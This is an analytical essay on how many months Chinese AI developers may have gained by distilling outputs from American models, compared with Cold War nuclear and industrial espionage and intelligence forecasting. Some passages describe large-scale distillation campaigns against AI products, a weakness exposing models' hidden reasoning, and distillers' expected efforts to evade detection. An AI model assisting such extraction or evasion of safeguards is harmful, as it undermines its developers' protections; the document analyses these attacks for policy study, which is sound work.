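A token count still doesn't measure what a company learned. Some messages contain a hard problem and its full solution, and others are requests to clean up a page of existing text. The thousandth solution to a type of problem teaches less than the first, and what the student model gains depends on its size and its developer's chips. The counts also leave out whatever the companies collected from other American developers, or from Anthropic without being noticed. Google documented more than 100,000 prompts in one campaign that targeted its models' reasoning.

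Message counts alone don't seem to predict capability. If Alibaba's 151 million messages are part of the September total of 180 million, Alibaba accounts for more than four fifths of that total, and Moonshot collected at most about a fifth as many messages as Alibaba. Yet Moonshot released China's strongest model that summer, Kimi K3. Alibaba may not have trained on its data yet. And if the American security agencies are right about Kimi K3, Moonshot had answers from Anthropic's strongest model, a few of which may be as useful as many ordinary ones.

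### The restrictions of autumn 2026

In August 2026, a weakness that gave Chinese companies access to the hidden reasoning of American models became known. Anthropic and OpenAI moved to close it and stepped up their efforts to detect distillation. Anthropic says the new measures have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent, at a cost of perhaps 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue, according to the Hindustan Times. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent, ChinaTalk reports.

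This comes close to an experiment. If distillation is worth 6.5 months, the gap should widen by several months once distillation stops, but if the sceptics are right, the gap should hardly change. In late November, Ahmed reported a lag of up to nine months, compared with three to six before, which seems to support the larger estimate.

But the nine months are a projection of what could happen if distillation becomes harder. The only measured gap in the article is Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months between the Chinese model GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, which is about the average since 2023. Ahmed also cites Artificial Analysis's index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla had found a difference of only three points on data up to 1 September. Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests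 in its index and added some on which Chinese models do worse, so part of the widening comes from the new tests.

The gap also grows between model releases. Kimi K3's gap was 4.4 months in mid-July and would have grown to 8.7 months by 25 November even without any restrictions, if Chinese companies had released nothing better. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the true gap depends on how much better that model is.

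Even a real widening of the gap wouldn't show that distillation was the cause, because Chinese companies lost access to chips at the same time. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies, and Ahmed cites a Reuters report that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, postponed releases because it had fewer advanced chips. At IFP's growth rate, a company falls 3.2 months further behind if it loses half its computing power or if its gain from distillation drops from a factor of 4 to a factor of 2, so an observer who sees a gap grow from six months to nine can't tell which happened.

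Restrictions on chips and on distillation could both have affected Kimi K3. According to IFP, the White House says Moonshot trained it on Nvidia chips rented in Thailand. The security agencies say Moonshot used Anthropic's data. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* notes that Anthropic acknowledges distillation at scale takes substantial computing power. A company that loses its rented chips therefore also loses some of the benefit of the answers it has already collected. Adding separate estimates for chips and distillation would count that loss twice.

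The 90 to 99 per cent cut is also uncertain, because Anthropic can count only the harvesting it detects and expects distillers to find ways around the new measures. Where the cut falls in that range matters too. On Lambert's assumption about message length, Alibaba's 151 million messages come to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. A 90 per cent cut would leave 150 to 380 billion, about as much as the three companies in the February disclosure collected in total, while a 99 per cent cut would leave 15 to 38 billion, roughly the size of the Olmo 3 set.

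The effects may also take until 2027 to appear. A model released in November probably learned from answers its developer collected in the summer, before the new measures. But losing rented chips can stop a training run immediately. Any slowdown visible by late November is therefore more likely to come from the chip rules, although The Information has reported that DeepSeek is already struggling with the hidden working.

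### How to separate the two causes

The best available evidence would be a comparison of companies that depend on distillation and rented chips to different degrees. Three stand out:

| Company | Distils American models | Exposure to the chip rules |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Its founder has forbidden it | Some, since it rents chips abroad |
| DeepSeek | Anthropic says so | Lower, since it is moving to Huawei's chips |
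| Zhipu | Anthropic says so | High, to judge by its delayed releases |

If DeepSeek and Zhipu fall behind in 2027 while ByteDance keeps pace, distillation is the more likely cause. If Zhipu falls behind and DeepSeek doesn't, the chip rules are the more likely cause. The comparison is imperfect because ByteDance is much richer and has data from its own apps, DeepSeek's engineers are losing time moving their software to Huawei's chips, and an outsider can't verify that ByteDance's staff obey the ban.

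Choosing companies for such a comparison is hard because a company's size is a poor guide to whether it distils. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent companies need distillation most, because they lack the user data that a large technology group can share with its AI division. It pointed out that Anthropic had not publicly accused any of the large groups, but Anthropic later named Alibaba, one of the largest, as by far the biggest collector.

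Comparing progress across skills would also help separate the effect of losing distillation from that of having fewer chips. Fewer chips should slow a company's progress in every skill, whereas losing distillation should hurt most in the skills it had been distilling, above all programming and long tasks with tools. Chinese models also measurably resemble American ones, according to the Hindustan Times. If new models resemble American ones less than earlier ones did, that would suggest that the defences work and that the companies have not found another way to get the same data.

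A firm answer would require each Chinese company's monthly message counts, the number of chips it rented, the dates of its training runs, and its scores on the same private tests before and after the restrictions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the message counts. Cloud companies have the rental records, and only the Chinese developers know when they started training each model and on what data.

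## What past technology transfers saved

Outsiders can't yet see what Chinese developers did with American models' outputs. Cold War technology transfers are better documented, because several archives have opened and some of the people involved have talked. Historians can often establish what a state took, when it arrived and who used it, but they still have to estimate when the state would have succeeded without it.

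### The Soviet atomic bomb

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed on 29 August 1949. Historians usually say that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. David Holloway, the best-known authority, based his book *Stalin and the Bomb* on the records of Soviet institutes and interviews with the scientists. According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), he concluded that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. Measured from the actual test, that is a saving of 1.3 to 3.3 years, so "one to two years" is at the low end of his range. A 1994 Federation of American Scientists report put the saving at about two years, "according to some estimates".

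The most valuable material came from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who joined the Los Alamos laboratory, where the Americans designed the bomb, with a British team. In June 1945 he gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The bomb worked by implosion, in which explosives around a plutonium core squeeze it until a chain reaction starts. Fuchs also explained why the bomb needed this difficult method. Plutonium atoms split on their own so often that the reaction starts too early if pieces of it come together slowly. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to experiment with and hadn't known this.

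In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview*, the historian says that Moscow had two more spies at Los Alamos, a young physicist and a machinist, so it could check one account against another. After the physicist Yakov Terletsky joined the secret police department that handled the material, he found about 10,000 pages of reports in its safes, according to *Notes on Dark Sun*, a summary of Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb.

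Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, read these reports and is probably the best witness to their value. He wrote that they let him bypass "many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem", but he didn't say how many months that saved. Most of his colleagues are poor witnesses, because he couldn't tell them where his ideas came from. *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History) records Holloway saying that Kurchatov got a great reputation for scientific intuition, which often turned out to be based on intelligence reports. A physicist who believed his own group had solved a problem would naturally underestimate what the spies contributed.

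Another way to estimate when the Soviet Union would have built a bomb without copying is to look at when its designers tested one of their own. They copied the American design for the first test, in 1949, because they were under pressure to finish quickly, as the chief designer Yulii Khariton told Holloway. The second test, in September 1951, used their own design and yielded 38 kilotons, about twice as much as the first. Without Fuchs, a bomb like this might have been their first. The comparison is imperfect because the designers had learned from the 1949 test, but they might also have finished their own design sooner if they hadn't been copying the American one.

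Soviet uranium production suggests a similar date. A bomb made of highly enriched uranium doesn't need implosion, because it can use a simple gun that fires one piece of uranium into another. Holloway says the Soviet Union would have tested this kind of bomb first if it had had the material, but it produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

| Evidence | First Soviet bomb without espionage | Time saved |
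|---|---|---|
| Holloway's estimate | 1951 or 1952 | 1.3 to 3.3 years |
| Test of the Soviet designers' own bomb | September 1951 | 2.1 years |
| First highly enriched uranium | 1951 at the earliest | At least 1.3 years |

The three rows aren't independent. Holloway knew about the other two dates, and the Soviet enrichment plants themselves drew on stolen information and German specialists.

### Whether uranium set the pace

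A plutonium bomb can't be tested until there is both a working design and enough plutonium. The Soviet Union had the American design more than four years before its first test.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1945 | Fuchs describes the plutonium bomb in detail |
| August 1945 | Stalin orders a crash programme after Hiroshima |
| 1946 | Soviet geologists find large uranium deposits in occupied Germany |
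| December 1946 | The experimental reactor starts |
| June 1948 | The first production reactor starts making plutonium |
| August 1949 | First test |

Kurchatov originally promised a bomb for 1947. Much of the delay came from problems with producing plutonium, not with the design. If the plutonium would not have been ready until the summer of 1949 anyway, the stolen design saved only the time beyond that date that Soviet designers would have needed to invent their own.

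In August 1945 the Soviet leadership didn't know where it would get its uranium. According to Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, a trust led by the United States controlled 97 per cent of the world's known supply, and the uranium shortage and weak heavy industry were among the factors that most slowed the Soviet project. Soviet ore was also poor. Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) reports that it often contained only 1 to 2 per cent uranium, while the Americans had ore with 50 per cent or more. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the Soviet project in some way, and about half of them were looking for uranium or mining it.

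In 1945 Khariton and a colleague found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town and shipped it to the Soviet Union. Khariton later said that, according to Kurchatov, it saved them a year in building the experimental reactor. This is second-hand testimony, and a year saved on one reactor needn't mean a year saved on the bomb. But if a year's delay to the reactor would have delayed the bomb test by as long, this one stockpile saved as much time as the lower estimate for all the spies combined.

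The uranium argument has two weaknesses. First, Stalin could speed up mining and construction by using prisoners and taking resources from a starving population, but Gordin points out that terror couldn't speed up the physics. Once the state had shortened the industrial work, research could have become the bottleneck, and stolen research would have been worth more. Second, the spies also reported on production. Haynes thinks Soviet scientists already had the theory and gained mainly engineering experience, such as which American methods of separating uranium or making plutonium had worked and which had wasted money.

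The historian Alex Wellerstein is more sceptical about production. In *Why spy?* (2015), he writes that the Soviets had some stolen information on how to make the material but had to work out most of the process themselves. He doubts that anyone can easily say how much time the spies saved, because Soviet scientists redid all the work independently. Khariton's team had to check Fuchs's description because they couldn't be sure it was reliable. But checking an answer is usually quicker than finding it, so one to two years remains a reasonable estimate. The uranium evidence is a reason to prefer the lower half of that range.

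### Help that the estimate doesn't count

Holloway's estimate covers only the time that spying saved. Without spies, the Soviet Union would still have seen Hiroshima and read the Smyth Report, the official account of the project that the American government published in 1945. It would also still have had about 200 specialists from Germany. Steury calls the certainty that a bomb could work an "incalculable advantage", and lists it among the things the CIA's analysts failed to allow for when they predicted a date for the Soviet test that was years too late. An estimate of the time saved by all foreign help would therefore come to more than two years, though nobody seems to have made one as carefully as Holloway made his.

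The estimate also can't be extended back to when the first secret arrived, because the Soviet Union made little use of its excellent intelligence for almost four years. A British report explaining how to build a uranium bomb reached Moscow in October 1941, but Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap, and the German army was advancing on the capital. Stalin set up a small research project in September 1942 but ordered a crash programme only after Hiroshima.

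The Soviet hydrogen bomb programme was close to a controlled experiment. In 1948 Fuchs gave the Soviet Union American ideas from 1946 for a bomb that would get most of its energy from fusing light atoms. The Soviet leadership set up two groups to work on such a weapon and gave the stolen material to only one. Holloway studied the records and found that the American concept was a dead end, according to The New York Review of Books. Andrei Sakharov, who belonged to the group without the material, proposed the design that the Soviet Union tested in August 1953. By November 1955 Soviet physicists had tested a far more powerful two-stage bomb, three years after the first American test of that kind.

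The Soviet Union trailed the United States by four years on the atomic bomb, for which Fuchs had passed on an accurate design, and by three years on the hydrogen bomb, for which his information was misleading. These lags are a poor measure of the value of espionage, because the Soviets had far more to build in 1945 than in 1950, when they already had reactors, uranium mines and experienced designers.

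### East German industry

A single weapon has one date of success, so the counterfactual is easy to define, but there is only one case to study. East Germany's spies collected information on many industries for decades, so economists can compare industries that received a lot of it with those that received little. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) makes this comparison using the records of the Stasi, the East German security service.

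"Industrial Espionage and Productivity" (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses every report from East German informants in the West between 1970 and 1989. Glitz and Meyersson matched the reports to industries and measured how far each East German industry lagged behind its West German counterpart in total factor productivity, the output that the amount of labour and machinery doesn't explain. The gap narrowed more in industries that received more information. They estimate that, without espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War.

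That percentage can be converted into a length of time in the same way as a gain in effective compute. If East German productivity was half the West German level in 1989, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would have been about 43 per cent of that level without the spies, so spying had made East German industry about 15 per cent more productive. At productivity growth of 2 per cent a year, that gain equals 7.2 years of progress, and at 4 per cent it equals 3.6. These savings accumulated over a twenty-year campaign and apply to the whole economy, not to any particular product.

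The main difficulty is that governments direct their spying at the same industries they invest in. If East Germany invested heavily in computers and also stole computer designs, the investment might explain some of the improvement. American Economic Association (2020) reproduces a chart from the study that plots East German output in two industries, one of them computers, against the number of reports received. Readers can't separate the two explanations using such a chart. Glitz and Meyersson therefore compared many industries over time and accounted for other channels of technology transfer, and the effect remained. This makes the result more credible, although no one could assign spies to industries at random.

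Relatively few high-quality reports accounted for most of the gains. This matches the evidence on distillation, where the number of messages a company collects is a poor guide to how much it learns. The gains were also larger in industries that were already close to the West German level, as expected if a recipient needs absorptive capacity to use what it steals.

Espionage may also have reduced East Germany's own research. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) warns that stolen technology competes with domestic research, with potentially far-reaching effects, and Glitz and Meyersson found some evidence of this in East Germany. Their estimate covers only the period up to 1989, and the effects of lost research can take longer to appear. East Germany ceased to exist in 1990, so nobody can observe how its industry would have been affected later.

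### The savings that Soviet ministries recorded

In September 1985, the CIA published some of the Soviet Union's own accounts of what it had saved by acquiring Western technology, in *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*. Soviet defence ministries sent lists of the Western equipment and documents they wanted to the Military-Industrial Commission, a central body that passed the requests to the intelligence services and other collectors. The ministries later reported what they had received and how much time and money it had saved them.

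In the paper's most striking example, Soviet aviation and radar engineers estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter had saved them about five years of development and 35 million roubles. The CIA estimated that this sum included more than a thousand man-years of labour. According to the paper, the documents served as the technical basis for new radars in the latest Soviet fighters.

The engineers who worked on these projects knew them at least as well as any outsider could, but they had reasons to exaggerate. A ministry that reported large savings could expect the spies to keep working on its requests, and the spies could use the same report to show their worth. Nobody had to build the radar without the American documents, so the five-year saving is a comparison with a plan or a guess. The CIA also had an interest. It selected the examples and published the paper while the American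 government was pressing for tighter export controls.

The time saved also depends on how many people would have done the work. A thousand man-years is five years' work for a team of 200 but one year's work for a team of 1,000. If the Soviet Union had considered the radar urgent and had engineers to spare, it could have assigned more of them to the project, and the documents would have saved the same amount of labour but less time.

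The Diplomat argues that Soviet acquisitions often led to technical dead ends. Computers are the usual example. In the late 1960s Soviet planners decided to copy IBM's mainframes instead of continuing with several designs of their own. This gave them access to a large stock of existing software, but their machines came out years after the American originals and the domestic designs declined. Recording only the months saved on the first copy would be accurate but would give the wrong impression of how copying affected the industry.

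### States that received nuclear help

Some governments have deliberately helped others build nuclear weapons. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) covers three kinds of "sensitive" assistance: help designing a weapon, supplies of weapons-grade material, and help building plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Kroenig compared countries that had received such assistance with countries that hadn't, using statistical methods to allow for differences such as industrial capacity and threats from rivals. Recipients were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons.

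Kroenig's result is about the chance of success, so converting it into time saved requires another assumption. Suppose a state has a 2 per cent chance of getting the bomb each year and foreign help doubles that to 4 per cent. If those chances never change, the average wait falls from 50 years to 25. But few governments would keep trying for 50 years, so the 25-year saving doesn't describe a real programme, and many states might never get the bomb without help.

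Selection bias is also a problem, because suppliers tend to help states that already want the bomb, and those states are more likely to get one anyway. Kroenig's controls reduce this bias, but a state's determination is hard to measure.

R. Scott Kemp argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that foreign help matters much less for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. He reviewed centrifuge programmes in some twenty countries and found that most of the successful ones had no foreign assistance, and that they often used small teams and fairly ordinary equipment. In his view, a developing country can now build simple centrifuges good enough to enrich uranium for a weapon, so export controls can't be relied on to stop it.

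The two findings are compatible, because a state that could build centrifuges alone may still build them sooner with help, and a state may be able to build them without ever deciding to. Kemp's evidence limits how much time a supplier can save a competent recipient, but it is less informative about weak ones. Libya bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but it still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in 2003. For a state in Libya's position, the help may have saved no time.

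### Why copying a weapon takes so long

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi attributed such failures to tacit knowledge. They interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories, who described judgements they had learned from colleagues and nuclear tests and could not fully write down. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that a new programme has to recreate much of this skill even with the documents. They argued that the world could partly lose the ability to make nuclear weapons if every designer stopped working.

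The evidence that transfers saved little time includes how long later bomb programmes took. Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952, although several of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Gordin notes that no country has built a bomb faster than the Americans, who took three and a half years. But none of the later programmes had the resources of the United States in wartime, so their slower pace doesn't show that stolen or shared knowledge saved little time. Britain might have needed eight years without its Los Alamos veterans.

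Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli extended the argument to conventional weapons in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), which compares two attempts at imitation. Before the First World War, Germany quickly learned to build battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. China, despite extensive cyber espionage, has struggled to match the American F-22 stealth fighter, above all in its engines. Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to complexity. A modern fighter has so many interacting parts, and making them takes so much specialised experience, that civilian manufacturers who could once have switched to military work no longer have the skills to copy one.

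Their theory fits engines better than software. A stolen engine drawing gives the dimensions of a turbine blade but not the skill to cast it, whereas someone who copies a program has a working product. Even for aircraft, the Chinese programme's slow progress doesn't show how much slower it would have been without the stolen files.

### Applying the cases to AI

Hiroshima made Soviet physicists certain that a bomb could work. In much the same way, an AI leader's announcement probably speeds up its competitors by showing them what is possible, and no security measure can prevent that. An analyst who attributes all of a follower's speed to theft therefore overstates the effect of theft, as would one who credited the spy Klaus Fuchs with the effect of Hiroshima.

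Advanced chips play much the same part in an AI programme as uranium did in the Soviet bomb programme. The hundred tons of uranium oxide the Soviets took from Germany suggest that a shipment of smuggled chips can be worth as much as a set of secrets. The parallel isn't exact, because a stolen training method reduces the need for chips, while Fuchs's drawings didn't increase the supply of ore.

Stolen model weights are a finished product, unlike any of the stolen weapon designs. Khariton's team took four years to build a bomb from Fuchs's description. The nearest nuclear equivalent to weights is weapons-grade material, one of the transfers on Kroenig's list, which spares the recipient the slowest part of the work. Estimates of the time saved that are based on the difficulty of copying weapons will therefore be too low for weights, though they may be closer for training methods.

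The pace of AI makes the historical figures hard to use directly. The Soviet Union would still have wanted the 1945 American bomb in 1951, while a two-year-old AI model has lost most of its value to a competitor. One possible adjustment is to use proportions instead of years. The Soviet Union was just over four years behind with its spies and would have been five to six years behind without them, so espionage removed a fifth to a third of the lag. If theft did the same for a country that is now seven months behind in AI, that country would have been about nine to ten and a half months behind without it, a saving of about two to three and a half months.

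This is less than the six and a half months, or half the lag, that the Institute for Progress attributes to distillation alone. The Soviet proportion isn't enough to refute that estimate, because it comes from a single case in an industry where plants took years to build.

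## How intelligence agencies have estimated foreign programmes

Historians know when the first Soviet nuclear test took place and estimate when it would have happened without spies. Intelligence agencies have to make their estimates while a programme is still secret. They usually try to predict when a foreign state will have a weapon, given whatever help it is getting, and rarely publish estimates of how much that help speeds up the programme.

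### From indicators to a date

Analysts begin with indicators, such as new plants, orders for unusual materials and the movements of specialists. They also need a model of the programme to estimate a completion date, because a photograph of a reactor doesn't show how long the remaining work will take. They often use their own country's programme as the model because it is the only one they know from the inside. They adjust it for differences between the two countries, including any foreign help. Then they state the most probable date, often with an earliest possible one, and how confident they are.

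A few estimates give one date with foreign help and another without it, and the difference is the time saved. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies jointly estimated that Iraq could make a nuclear weapon within several months to a year if it obtained enough weapons-grade material abroad. Without it, they judged, Iraq probably couldn't make one until 2007 to 2009, because it had little experience with centrifuges. On these estimates, the foreign material would have saved Iraq roughly three to seven years.

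The agencies had moderate confidence in the later date, which assumed Iraq got no foreign material. The State Department's intelligence bureau declined to give a date because it saw no persuasive evidence that Iraq had restarted its programme. After the invasion of 2003, American inspectors concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991 and made no concerted effort to revive it. The agencies may still have been right that Iraq could have built a bomb quickly from foreign material. But the later date also assumed an active programme, which Iraq didn't have, so the estimated saving of three to seven years wasn't real.

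### The forecast of the first Soviet test

In the CIA's own study of its failure to foresee the Soviet bomb, Steury traces the forecasts from one report to the next.

| Date of report | Forecast of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 at the very earliest |
| December 1947 | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |
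| 24 August 1949 | Same as July 1948 |

The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last report. The test came almost four years before the date the analysts had considered most probable and most of a year before the earliest date they had thought possible. Steury writes that their projections had become more precise but less accurate.

In their June 1947 report, the analysts thought the Soviet Union had at best a small pilot reactor, like the one the Americans first ran in December 1942. The Americans had tested a bomb 31 months after that, so the analysts added 31 months to June 1947 and called the result, January 1950, the "absolute lower limit" for a Soviet bomb.

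Steury concludes that American experience did not offer a valid timeline for the Soviet programme. The dates suggest that the problem lay less in the timeline than in how the analysts used it. The first Soviet reactor started in December 1946, half a year before the report, and the bomb followed 32 months later, almost exactly the same interval as in the American programme. The match may be partly luck, since the Soviet Union had stolen designs but poorer ore. If the analysts had assumed that the Soviet Union would work as fast as the United States, their estimate would have been within a few months of the true date. Instead, they treated that assumption as the worst case, and their most probable date was more than three years later.

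### Why the analysts expected a slower programme

The analysts thought a shortage of uranium would hold the Soviet Union back. They relied on prewar geological surveys that showed little good ore on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union was mining usable deposits in the Urals from 1946. The analysts also assumed that Western export controls were working, and in March 1948 they judged that Soviet atomic plants were short of laboratory equipment.

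Some evidence pointed the other way. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had begun making very pure calcium, which can be used to separate uranium metal from its ore. By January the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States produced three to five tons a year. No other use would have required so much calcium that pure. Shipping papers later showed three rail cars of it leaving for a Soviet uranium factory. The CIA calculated that the plant's monthly output was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal.

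The analysts saw that the calcium implied two large plutonium reactors. But they estimated that the Soviet Union had only 514 tons of uranium oxide and 2,200 tons of uranium still in the ground, too little for a project of that size. They trusted the ore estimate over the calcium evidence. Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA scientist at the time, blamed hubris. Steury suggests that the analysts, who were mostly physicists and engineers, were more comfortable with survey data than with reports from informants.

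An analyst could make a similar mistake by inferring China's AI progress from the number of chips it should have under export controls. Official sales figures don't include smuggled chips or chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A new model that needed more computing power than the estimate allows would suggest that the estimate was too low, as the calcium did.

### What leaving out foreign help did to the forecast

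The analysts made no allowance for espionage, for the information the Americans had published or for the Soviet Union's certainty that a bomb could work. As late as July 1950, they didn't believe that Soviet spies in the American project had helped the Soviet programme. This was partly because they thought a shortage of ore cancelled out any advantage from spies or German scientists. That reasoning is sound when material is the bottleneck, but they had misjudged the ore supply.

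Historians usually say espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. If the CIA had subtracted that from its forecast, its most probable date for the first Soviet bomb would have moved from mid-1953 to between mid-1951 and mid-1952, still two to three years late. Ignoring espionage therefore explains a quarter to a half of the error. Most of the rest probably came from underestimating Soviet industry and Stalin's willingness to put the bomb ahead of everything else.

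A forecast that ignores foreign help in effect estimates when the programme would have succeeded without it. Anyone who used the CIA's forecast that way after the test would have credited foreign help with saving almost four years, about twice the upper end of the usual estimate of the time the spies saved. When a follower succeeds earlier than expected, the date alone can't show whether it stole something or the forecasters underrated it.

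### What the scientists predicted

The forecasts that Gordin collected from many people outside the CIA range from two years to never. The table compares some of them, and a British intelligence forecast that Steury cites, with the actual date.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | Six years | 2.1 late |
| Leslie Groves, head of the American bomb project | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy | 11 to 16 late |
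| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | Perhaps two years | 1.7 early |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | Five years | About 2 late |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | At least four years | At least 2.7 late |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | January 1951 | 1.4 late |
| CIA | July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953 | 3.8 late |

People with more access to secrets tended to predict later dates for the first Soviet bomb. Groves knew that his side controlled nearly all the world's known uranium, and he had a poor opinion of Soviet engineers. Physicists who had met their Soviet colleagues before the war thought them fully capable of building a bomb. Gordin thinks the physicists' estimates were closer to the actual date partly for the wrong reason, since no forecaster had allowed for how hard Stalin could push mining and industry.

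Some forecasters also had a stake in the answer. The newly created Air Force, which would deliver American atomic bombs, expected the Soviet Union to have a bomb soon. The Navy, which may have feared becoming obsolete, expected a Soviet bomb later. Each could find data to support its view.

Many of the forecasts were for about five years, but this agreement meant little. Some forecasters may have had a first test in mind and others a stockpile or a working reactor, and most didn't specify. People who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949. Gordin notes that the two dates the CIA gave in 1948 both fit this pattern, since mid-1950 was five years after the first American explosions and mid-1953 was five years after the forecast. A prediction that China will "catch up" in AI within some number of months is just as vague unless the forecaster names the capability and the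 test for it.

### How accurate such estimates have been since

The CIA famously expected the first Soviet bomb later than it came. *Misestimation* (Montgomery and Mount, 2014) reviews the American record on foreign nuclear programmes and finds errors in both directions, including many overestimates of a state's progress. Overestimates attract less attention because no explosion reveals them. When the expected bomb doesn't appear, the agency can predict a later date.

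After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear programme was far more advanced than American intelligence agencies had believed. In 2002, the agencies overestimated the programme, possibly in part because they didn't want to underestimate it again.

The forecast of China's first test went wrong in much the same way as the Soviet one. In August 1964 satellite photographs showed that a test site in western China could be ready in about two months. But the American agencies judged that, on balance, China would not test before the end of the year, because they thought it didn't have enough nuclear material. By late September the American government had changed its view and announced that a test might be near, and Gordin counts this as a success. China tested on 16 October, with a bomb that used enriched uranium, not the plutonium the analysts had expected.

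Intelligence analysts do better on more ordinary questions. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what happened. Most of the forecasts were about political and military events in the Middle East and Africa, and analysts had given each a numerical probability. These probabilities explained about three quarters of the variation in outcomes. The analysts were also well calibrated, and when they erred they were usually underconfident, so events they considered probable happened more often than they had indicated. Senior analysts did better than junior ones.

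This doesn't show that agencies can date a secret weapons programme well. A forecast that one country won't attack another in the next six months is often easy, and the analyst soon learns whether it was right. A forecast of a country's first nuclear test may take years to resolve, and each country has only one first test. An analyst who estimates how much time a theft saved never learns whether the estimate was right, because nobody can observe when the programme would have succeeded without the theft, so the calibration of such estimates can't be measured directly.

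### What "likely" means in an American assessment

Intelligence agencies used to choose words for probability freely, and readers often misunderstood them. In 1951 an American estimate described a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the text what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

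The American agencies now have a common standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, usually called ICD 203. Its 2015 version assigns a range of probabilities to each expression:

| Expression | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1 to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5 to 20% |
| Unlikely | 20 to 45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45 to 55% |
| Likely | 55 to 80% |
| Very likely | 80 to 95% |
| Almost certain | 95 to 99% |

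In December 1947 the CIA was "almost certain" that the Soviet Union could not produce a bomb before 1951. By the modern table of probability terms, that wording would give what actually happened, a bomb before 1951, a chance of at most 5 per cent. One such miss doesn't prove poor calibration, since events with a 5 per cent chance should happen one time in twenty. But the CIA repeated a similar forecast for years without new evidence to support it.

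ICD 203 separates probability from confidence, which depends on the quality of the sources and the reasoning. An analyst who has examined a fair coin can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is one half, but might give a foreign laboratory the same chance of success with low confidence after hearing one rumour about it. The directive tells analysts not to put a probability and a level of confidence in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

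An estimate of time saved needs both a probability and a level of confidence. For example, an agency might write that a theft is likely to have saved a state at least three months. In a separate sentence, it might add that it has low confidence in this judgement because it knows little about the state's own research. A reader could then dispute the number of months, the probability or the evidence.

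### Official statements about what a theft saved

American officials assessing the effect of espionage on a rival have tended to say that it helped without saying how much. In April 1999 the American intelligence agencies published a summary of their assessment of Chinese nuclear espionage. China had obtained basic design information on several modern American warheads, and the agencies concluded that stolen information had let Chinese designers concentrate on the most promising approaches and had probably accelerated their work on future weapons. But China had also learned from publications, conferences, contacts with foreign scientists and its own research, and the agencies wrote that they could not determine how much each had contributed.

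A committee of the House of Representatives was less cautious a month later. It claimed that the thefts had let China develop and test modern weapons sooner than would otherwise have been possible, but it didn't say how much sooner.

The American and British governments have published estimates, in months, of the gap between countries in AI, such as CAISI's eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and the British AI Security Institute's four to seven months for cyber tasks. Neither appears to have published an estimate of how many months Chinese companies gained from distillation or theft.

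### The American advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made the most detailed official accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, which they call Z.AI, had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They also wrote that companies that do this on an industrial scale "see significantly shorter AI development timelines" and spend less on training.

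The summary of the advisory doesn't define "significantly" in months or state what the agencies compared the timelines with. The word could mean a saving of two months or the Institute for Progress's figure of six and a half. The passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot list the American models and the skills involved, but don't estimate the time saved. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of 5.6 million dollars misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data, but they don't give a corrected figure.

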